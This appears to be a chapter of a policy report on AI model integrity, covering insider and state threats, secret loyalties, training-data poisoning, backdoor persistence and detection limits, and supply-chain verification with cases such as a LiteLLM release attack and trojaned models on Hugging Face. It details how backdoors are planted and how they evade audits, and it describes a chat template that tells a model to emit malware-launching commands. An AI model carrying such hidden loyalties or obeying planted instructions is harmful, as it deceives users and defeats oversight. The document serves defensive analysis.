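Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, rank states as the group most likely to attack an AI model's integrity. They point to states' strategic reasons, large budgets and record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. States hold back because they risk diplomatic trouble or retaliation if the victim identifies them.

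Banerjee and Aarne rank insiders next, as moderately likely to try. Insiders know the systems and the gaps in monitoring, but they risk prison. Terrorist groups are also rated moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, since most could manage only crude attacks such as planting text on public websites. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents as a threat for the near future. They leave criminal gangs off the list of main suspects because stealing data or demanding a ransom pays better for less work.

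This ranking is the two researchers' judgement, not a count of incidents. The categories also overlap, because a state may find it easiest to recruit an insider. The argument about criminals depends on the attack being technically difficult. Tampering with a leading model's training is difficult, but the Grok changes took a sentence or two of English. A medicine supplier that wanted to win the ministry's contracts could more plausibly afford to bribe someone to edit a system prompt than to train a backdoor.

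Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about executives because a chief executive can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would review it. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what leaders do when nobody can hold them to account. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also lists an AI company executive and a hostile state among those a model might secretly serve. Banerjee and Aarne also warn about junior researchers, who work directly on the data and weights and attract less attention than executives do.

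No AI executive is known to have ordered a hidden change of this kind. Volkswagen is perhaps the closest of the three precedents, because it sold cars whose software reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. Outside researchers exposed the deception by measuring emissions on the road. Employees who knew about the software had not exposed it, so it is unsafe to assume that someone inside a company will always speak up.

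### Will states place people inside AI companies?

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI can carry out AI research on its own. He argues that a state that controlled a widely used American model would gain a great deal of influence, possibly without the US government knowing. Two intelligence services considered Crypto AG's customers valuable enough to buy the whole company, which supports the general idea.

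In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for China's benefit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding copied documents and did not alter a model, but the case shows that a leading AI company can employ someone who betrays it to benefit a foreign state. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against insiders working with a state's intelligence service. Companies have little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so the admission deserves some weight.

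Prosecution is one reason an insider might refuse. In August 2026, Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported that an engineer had been sentenced to five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. American law is less settled. Banerjee and Aarne say that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has decided whether it covers employees who corrupt a model using access their employer gave them. Prosecution also will not deter an insider who expects to leave for a country that will not extradite them.

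Banerjee notes that an employee caught tampering is likely to lose any chance of working at an AI company again, which would also keep that person from trying again. A state whose agent is caught would lose someone who may have taken years to place, but it can recruit another or break in over the internet.

The number of people involved in training is a third deterrent. An engineer can easily corrupt a private copy of a model, but must then get it past the teams that test and release the official one. Each additional accomplice is another person who might confess. This protection may not last. Banerjee expects attackers to have AI agents do the technical work, and the people those agents replace would no longer be there to notice. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need human supporters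 to seize power.

### Limiting what one person can do

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires, for only as long as they need it. At the ministry's vendor, someone who writes tests should not be able to replace the model file. If the account from Tian's former colleagues is true, an intern could alter files that other teams' training depended on, and tighter permissions might have prevented much of the damage.

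Banerjee and Aarne suggest applying the same principle to knowledge by having separate teams build the different filters for training data, so that few people know how to get harmful examples past all of them. They acknowledge that this would slow the work and could make the filters worse. It would also give more power to the few people who still understood the whole system.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, an engineer who prepares an update might need a colleague's approval before another team can release it. An attacker would then have to steal two sets of credentials or blackmail two people. But reviewers can miss even a line in plain English, as xAI's did in February 2025. A second person helps only if they read the change carefully and feel free to reject it.

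A system administrator can edit ordinary logs. Tamper-resistant logs prevent this, for example by using storage that lets a computer add entries but never change or erase them. The vendor can also send a copy of the logs to machines run by a different team. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to the training data and recording who approved each release. Saving the model's complete state at every training step would give investigators more evidence, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to require an impractical amount of storage.

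A log that nobody can alter may still be wrong. Tian's former colleagues allege that the training program reported a normal step size while using a larger one. Tamper-resistant storage would have preserved the false figure. The vendor therefore needs some measurements from a system that the people running the training cannot modify, and someone to read them. Banerjee and Aarne propose regularly slipping known harmful examples into the data to see whether the filters catch them. This could reveal that someone has weakened a filter even if the logs look normal.

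Staff vetting consists of background checks before hiring and repeat checks afterwards. It can uncover a false identity, undisclosed foreign employment or debts that would make someone easier to bribe. It is less likely to detect a recent grievance, and it does not prevent someone from using a stolen password. Vetting that treats particular nationalities as suspect could make honest staff less willing to report approaches from foreign governments.

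Whistleblower protection matters most when the attacker is an executive, because an engineer who receives an improper order can't safely report it to the person who gave it. The engineer needs a channel to independent directors or a regulator, legal protection against dismissal, and a confidentiality agreement that does not forbid the disclosure. The same channel would help an employee who is being blackmailed, provided the company responds to an early report with help rather than punishment.

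Many of these measures slow down legitimate work, which Banerjee and Aarne give as a reason companies have been reluctant to adopt them. The ministry would also struggle to find out whether its vendor had adopted them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends giving regulators details of insider defences in confidence, since publishing them could help an attacker. A customer would then rely on the regulator to judge those defences, and a foreign customer might rely on another country's regulator.

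### AI agents with staff access

Vendors and their customers now give some of the access that only staff used to have to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies should treat a model with access to classified networks as a possible insider and monitor it continuously, as they would a person with a security clearance.

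Least privilege and logging work on AI agents as well as on people, but the threat of prison doesn't deter agents. Agents also give a human insider a new way to hide their involvement. If an engineer tells an agent to add poisoned examples to the training data, the log may show only that the agent added them, so the vendor also has to record who gave the instruction. Banerjee suggests that monitoring what staff ask AI agents to do may be easier than monitoring the agents' work, because an attacker has to describe the attack clearly enough for the agent to carry it out.

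## Hidden behaviour and why automated checks miss it

An attacker who can change a vendor's model still has to get the changed version past testing. The difficulty depends largely on the payload, the harmful behaviour that the attacker plants. A model that misbehaves constantly will soon fail a test, but one with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include its trigger, the condition that sets off the harmful behaviour. Nearly all the evidence on such payloads comes from laboratory experiments on models much smaller than the leading vendors' products.

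### Four kinds of payload

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* compares hidden loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. These two properties also help order simpler payloads from the most fixed to the most general.

A model with a **consistent bias** slants every answer it gives on some subject. In one harmless example, researchers produced a model that names the United Kingdom whenever someone asks for its favourite country, according to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because ordinary evaluations can reveal it fairly easily.

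**A fixed-trigger backdoor** makes the model do a specific thing under a specific condition. For example, it might switch from English to German after a certain phrase. Researchers have built many such backdoors, and the trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure.

**A narrow secret loyalty** favours a particular principal, but only in particular circumstances. For example, a model might promote one chess club to users who have just moved to town and want to meet people, but treat all clubs alike with everyone else. The experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* produced a harmful loyalty of this kind in models of three sizes. Each model acted on its loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations that lacked the triggering condition.

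**A general secret loyalty** gives a model a goal without specifying how to pursue it. A model loyal to the chess club might suggest the club's hall for an office party, rank its grant application first, and do nothing for the club when it suspected that someone was checking. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a loyalty this broad. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three requirements for a catastrophic version: the attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone else's behalf, but expected that to change soon.

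One deployed model has behaved in a way that slightly resembles a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and had emerged from information the model had about its own origins, so the case has no known attacker.

The health ministry's two worries fall in the middle of this range. Favouring one medicine supplier when comparing bids would be a narrow secret loyalty. Writing weaker code for the patient-records system would be a fixed-trigger backdoor, with the system's file names as the trigger. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of payload, but not these two examples, and not in a leading vendor's released product.

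### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to plant a behaviour. Researchers used to describe the amount as a percentage of the data, which suggested that poisoning would become impractical as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

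The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger models received more text, as is normal, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Into each training set the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

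For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 620,000. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen passages of the same length would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller experiments, where they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more.

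In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a sharp threshold when they poisoned the training data of customer-service AI agents to make them leak users' details. Out of about 4,000 training examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 caused leaks in about 1% of tests, and 100 caused leaks in 97%.

Banerjee and Aarne take Souly and colleagues' 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a language model of any size. That goes beyond the evidence, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and the payload was very simple. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. An insider at the vendor could add far more than 250 documents, so the result matters mainly because it shows how few poisoned documents there may be for colleagues to find.

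### Whether the backdoor survives later training

An insider who poisons an early stage of training needs the backdoor to last through the later stages, as does a hostile supplier whose model the ministry's vendor will train further. The best-known early evidence that a backdoor can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). They gave models a backdoor for writing vulnerable code and found that it remained active after safety training, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Several groups have since tested training sequences closer to the ones vendors use to build agents.

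In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. The finished agent still had a backdoor that made it run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's computer.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. The researchers let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. In their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. The file path is also more useful to an attacker because it can turn up on the victim's machine without anyone placing it there. With that trigger, success rose with model size,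 from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and every time on web-browsing tasks.

Zhan and colleagues first got a more reassuring result when clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of their backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20% in three models that write software. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed, then barely changed these rates. But when the researchers strengthened the backdoor before handing over the model, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter version still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. They used only 100 triggered inputs per test, so differences of a few percentage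 points mean little.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, similarly found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one they designed to last kept over 99%.

Later training can deactivate some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data outlasted post-training for three of four attack goals. The effects persisted less strongly for the fourth goal, getting the model to break its safety rules.

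These mixed results may be because later training mostly changes the behaviour it exercises. Preference training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests removed the backdoor that made it comply with them. A backdoor that sends data to a stranger after a rare trigger never activates during clean training, so nothing corrects it directly. When Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a backdoored agent only for completing tasks, its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack's success rate stayed above 99%.

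A ministry that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data may weaken a backdoor but cannot be sure of removing it.

### What each check examines

**Benchmarks** measure ability using fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. When Hu and colleagues tested versions of their largest model before post-training, the poisoned ones averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, and more than the same models had completed before fine-tuning, so a customer comparing scores would have seen an improvement.

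Regression tests run the same inputs through the old and new versions of a model and flag anything that got worse. If a payload doesn't affect ordinary work, the tests have nothing to flag. In everyday conversations, the models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* assigned almost the same probabilities to words as the original models did, and most regression tests compare versions far less closely than that.

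**Safety tests** send the model dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. They cover the harms their designers listed, such as help with weapons. They would miss a slightly unfair comparison of medicine bids, because neither the request nor the answer looks dangerous.

Many vendors also use guardrail models, separate models that label text as safe or harmful. Boisvert and colleagues had four of them screen training data that contained directly poisoned examples, and none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. On the customer-service data, the guardrail with the highest catch rate also flagged 52% of the harmless examples, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that such work normally involves. Guardrails that monitored the finished agents at work also made little difference. Guardrails have difficulty because whether an action is harmful depends on context. For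 example, sending a customer's details to an outside service may be theft or a legitimate part of the job, depending on the task.

One guardrail did much better in a different test, catching 69% of the examples from booby-trapped web pages and raising no false alarms. But the several hundred poisoned examples it missed would have been enough to plant a backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning has changed a model. It caught every malicious task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, which is too many false alarms for a vendor to keep it running. The detector learns what is normal from sample data, and even fairly similar samples were not close enough to the agents' real work.

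**Malware scanners** search files for known malicious code and for instructions that would run when someone opened the file. They are useful against an impostor who hides a program inside a model file, but they can correctly report no malware in a model whose weights contain a backdoor. Such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers that produce a harmful result when the model multiplies and adds them. Banerjee and Aarne contrast it with a change to conventional code, which security tools can flag.

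A vendor can also screen its training data for suspicious examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an AI monitor picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although its accuracy fell as they became rarer. Screening worked much less well on the pro-British bias. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* reports that the bias passed from one model to another through examples with no open reference to Britain. Even a judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked could not stop it. The ministry cannot screen data it never sees, and an insider may run the vendor's screening.

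### The sampling problem

A behavioural test can find a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If a tester draws inputs at random from a pool in which a fraction *p* contain the trigger, the probability that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the tester needs (1 − *p*)^*n* to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the tester needs about 3/*p* tests.

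| How often the trigger appears in test inputs | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| One particular 12-letter passphrase, when the tester guesses at random | About 2.9 × 10^17 |

A vendor could run 3,000 tests in an afternoon and could afford 3 million if it thought them worthwhile. But no one could realistically find the passphrase by guessing. There are 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16, possible strings of 12 letters, so a tester who tried a million different ones every second would need about 2,900 years to get through 95% of them.

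These figures are a best case for the tester, because they apply only if the model always misbehaves when it meets the trigger and the test always detects the misbehaviour. Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 1,000, the model misbehaves 70% of the time when it meets the trigger, and the test detects one biased bid comparison in ten. The chance of catching the model in any one test is then 0.001 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 in 100,000, and the tester needs about 43,000 tests.

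The value of *p* also depends on whose inputs the tester uses. If a backdoor responds to the file names in the ministry's patient-records system, the vendor's general tests may never include those names, in which case *p* is zero and running more of them won't help. The same names might appear in every test the ministry runs on copies of its real files. Customers therefore have a good reason to test updates on their own work, but this won't expose a trigger that the attacker plans to supply later, such as a passphrase hidden in a supplier's bid.

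*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still produce dangerous ones among billions of real requests. The researchers forecast such failures by measuring how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, then projecting how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. A deliberate backdoor may defeat this method, because a well-made one could keep the chance of misbehaviour near zero on every input without the trigger, leaving no trend to project.

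Clean test results still have some value. If 10,000 random tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves detectably on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of that kind. A service that answers a million such requests a day could still give up to about 300 bad answers daily.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests can't always solve this problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results about whether the bank could detect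 this.

The first concerns a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. If they do, an attacker can add a backdoor to a classifier trained by any method, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The backdoor checks each input for a digital signature and activates only if the signature is valid. Seeing some validly signed inputs does not help anyone forge another. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

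The second result concerns a bank that can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers a much smaller class of models, random Fourier feature classifiers, which are networks with a single hidden layer where the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last set. The attacker follows the training procedure but replaces the random numbers with specially prepared ones. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe, no feasible test can distinguish the prepared numbers from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. These backdoors have a weakness that the signature version lacks, because someone who has seen one application before and after the alteration can work out how to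 alter any other.

Researchers have also shown how to rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but the standard method of fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore offers no guarantee against an attacker who designs the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. That is a fair conclusion, but it does not mean that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. They proved that a skilled attacker can make certain kinds of undetectable backdoor, but a less careful attacker may make one that is easy to find. Their stronger result also depends on a first layer that stays random, whereas language models have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could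 be made to survive further training.

Most experiments on language models plant backdoors differently, through poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this method would probably leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit. When an attacker trains a model on examples labelled "trigger" and "not trigger", the model has to learn the rule that separates them. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

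Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions scored 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

This is only partly reassuring for the ministry. The defender needs the weights and many inputs known to contain the trigger, and only the attacker is likely to have such inputs before an attack. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers, and it worked well unless the trigger required nine or ten separate phrases to appear together. But the search was given the backdoor's response in advance.

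The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness in training. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues edited weights this way in 2024 to build cryptographic triggers into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A hostile owner or a senior insider at the vendor might well have the access this requires, unlike an outsider who plants text on public websites. The ministry has most reason to fear attackers with that access, so the limit Kaneko proved is least useful where the threat is greatest.

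### Why broad misbehaviour is easier to catch

By the same arithmetic, an attack is easier to detect if the attacker wants frequent results. If a model visibly misbehaves on one input in 20, 59 random tests have a 95% chance of detecting the misbehaviour.

Bias takes more work to detect because no single answer proves it. The ministry could give the model pairs of equally good medicine bids and swap the suppliers' names at random. A fair model would choose each supplier about half the time. If the model chose a favoured supplier 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would give the ministry an 80% chance of noticing, with a one-in-20 risk of a false alarm. If the model chose that supplier only 51% of the time, the ministry would need about 20,000 comparisons. An attacker can therefore hide a bias by making it weak, but gains less from it. The ministry would also have to suspect a preference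 among suppliers before it would think to run this test.

A broad payload may also be harder to plant unnoticed. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a secret loyalty that works in many situations probably needs more training data than a simple trigger, which would give the vendor's filters more chances to catch some of it. An experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* partly supports this. A fixed-trigger backdoor reached nearly 100% success within 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took hold more slowly and levelled off at about 70%.

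Planted behaviour can also spread further than the attacker intended. One less carefully trained model in that experiment acted on its loyalty in about a fifth of the conversations where it should not have. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* mentions a better-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models began to praise violence and the enslavement of humans. An attacker whose model did that would be caught quickly. But according to the essay, such accidents probably won't hold attackers back for long, because recent experiments have produced loyalties that stayed within their intended limits.

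If a single success is valuable enough, an attacker can avoid most of these risks by making the model act rarely. Steering the ministry's medicine purchases would take many biased comparisons over months or years, but getting into its patient records might take only one weakened login check, which the model writes when it sees a particular file name.

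## What hashes, signatures and training records prove

A tester looking for a hidden payload has to guess what might trigger it. Checking whether anyone has changed a file is much easier because it doesn't require knowing what the file does. Software companies have long used hashes and digital signatures for this. Both also work on model files, although an unchanged file can still be dangerous.

### Checking a file against its hash

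Suppose the health ministry's vendor finishes version 5 of its model and saves it as a single large file. A simple release has four steps.

1. The vendor runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public standard that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
2. The vendor publishes that string.
3. The ministry downloads the file and runs the same function on its own copy.
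4. The ministry's installer compares the two strings and stops if even one character differs.

A tiny change to the input produces a completely different hash. SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. If someone altered one of the model's billions of weights, the ministry would get a different hash. There are 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, so an attacker has no realistic hope of finding, by trial and error, an altered file with the same hash as the genuine one.

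The choice of hash function matters most when the vendor itself may be dishonest. Researchers have made pairs of different files that share a hash under MD5, an older function. A dishonest vendor could show an inspector the harmless file in a pair and send customers the malicious one. SHA-256 was designed to make such pairs infeasible to find.

The ministry must get the published hash by a separate route from the file, such as a site run by different people. Otherwise, an intruder could replace both. The ministry can also use published hashes to check files it already has. After an attack in March 2026, the company behind the software tool LiteLLM audited its earlier releases and published SHA-256 hashes for the clean ones in its *Security Update* (2026).

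### Signatures, pinned versions and public logs

With hashes alone, the ministry needs a new trustworthy hash for every release. With digital signatures, it needs only one trustworthy key. The vendor computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and the ministry checks the signature with the matching public key, which it has to obtain only once. A valid signature shows that someone able to use the private key signed this exact file. It does not identify that person or show that they acted freely, and after a sale the new owner has the key.

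Pinning means telling an installer to accept one chosen version and ignore later ones. Unlike a pin to a hash, a pin to a version number depends on the vendor not replacing the file behind that number. A label such as "latest" doesn't pin a version, because the vendor moves it to each new release.

Even with these precautions, a vendor could make a special version 5 for the ministry, sign it properly and send everyone else the ordinary one. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public list of hashes that anyone can read and the operator can only add to. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value summarises the whole list. In a log of a million files, about 20 of these intermediate hashes are enough to prove that a file is on the list, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Anyone who kept an earlier summary can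 also check whether the old list is still the beginning of the new one.

If the ministry refuses every file that isn't on the log, the vendor has to list the special version publicly, where an outsider could ask why there are two version 5s. This works only if someone checks the log. A dishonest log operator could show different lists to different readers, so readers need to compare summaries of the lists they see.

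| Check | What a successful result establishes | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the vendor hashed | Anyone with the file and a trustworthy copy of the hash |
| Signature | Someone with the use of the vendor's private key signed this exact file | Anyone with the file and the vendor's genuine public key |
| Pinned hash | The file is the one the customer chose earlier | The customer |
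| Transparency log | The vendor listed this file publicly | Anyone, including people who don't use the model |

### Changes made before approval

Suppose an engineer at the vendor wants to plant a backdoor. After the vendor has tested and approved version 5, the engineer swaps the file on the download server. The ministry's installer finds that the file's hash doesn't match that of the approved version and stops.

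The second engineer adds 250 poisoned documents to the training data before anyone tests the model. The model passes its tests, and the vendor approves, hashes and signs it. The hash of the ministry's copy matches, but this proves only that the ministry received the same backdoored model that the vendor signed.

A hash can show that the delivered model is the approved one, but not that the approved model is safe. Signatures, pins and logs have the same limit, because none of them involves examining what the model does. They still make an attack harder, because an intruder who can reach only the download server gains nothing from that access and has to get into training or approval, where more people may be watching.

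The vendor also has to hash everything that affects the model's behaviour. When an xAI employee edited Grok's system prompt in February 2025, a hash of Grok's weights would have stayed the same. A complete list of hashes for the ministry's model would cover the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers got a malicious release of LiteLLM through its developer's own build and signing system. LiteLLM is ordinary software that many organisations use to reach their models. It gives programs one interface to more than 100 models, and a LiteLLM server may hold the access keys for every model an organisation uses.

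In the March attack, intruders used a stolen token, which stands in for a password, to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The company then tightened its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes, including separate repositories for testing and releasing, release labels that nobody can reassign, and signatures on Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software). Users could check these signatures to confirm that an image came from LiteLLM.

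*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the maintainers' own report on the October attack. On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The token gave the attacker full control of the company's code without any further login check. The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes.

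Next, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

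LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature on that morning's image proved only that LiteLLM's system had signed it. Because the signature was real, a customer who checked it would have had no reason to reject the image.

The malicious version stole passwords and keys and installed a way for the attacker to run further code. It ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00, froze the PyPI release by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20. The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to Park's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). That figure includes automated copying, so fewer computers may have been infected.

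Customers who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were those who used the company's private channel for businesses. But Park adds that the private channel was already distributing fixes for security flaws that LiteLLM planned to disclose on 27 October. A customer who stayed pinned for too long would have avoided the malicious release but missed those fixes.

Comparing files helped where the signature did not. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), the security company SafeDep compared the hashes of the release's source files with those of LiteLLM's public code. The files matched a later version than the one the release supposedly came from, except for five that had been edited. Four of these contained a change that earlier legitimate releases also had. The fifth had an extra line, found in no public version of LiteLLM's code,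 that added the malicious folder to the installed package.

This comparison worked because SafeDep used the public code, which the attacker had left clean, instead of anything the release system had produced. The attacker could have changed the public code too, but programmers could then have read the change.

On 15 November, LiteLLM announced that it had stopped signing releases with a stored key. Its system now obtains a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no permanent key to steal. An intruder who controls the release system, as the October attacker did, could presumably still obtain a valid certificate.

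### Model files armed after upload

A month later, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). All five used GGUF, a format people use to run models on their own computers.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the five malicious models on 22 and 24 November, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Each file contained a program for remotely controlling Windows computers, hidden after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the program did nothing at first.

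On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote each model's chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The new template contained an instruction to the model to begin every answer with a line of computer commands. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies from before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the instruction that triggers it. A user who pinned one of those copies would have avoided the trigger but would still have had the malware on disk. Customers who pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM, by contrast, avoided the entire attack.

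Pinning would do less against a backdoor in a model's weights, because the attacker may not need an update to activate it. If the trigger is a phrase in a medicine supplier's bid, the ministry itself will feed the phrase to the pinned model. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, found that attackers often plant something at one time and activate it later through a different part of the system. It also found that many recommended defences have little testing behind them. Of the 660 links its sources drew between an attack and a safeguard, researchers had directly assessed only 278.

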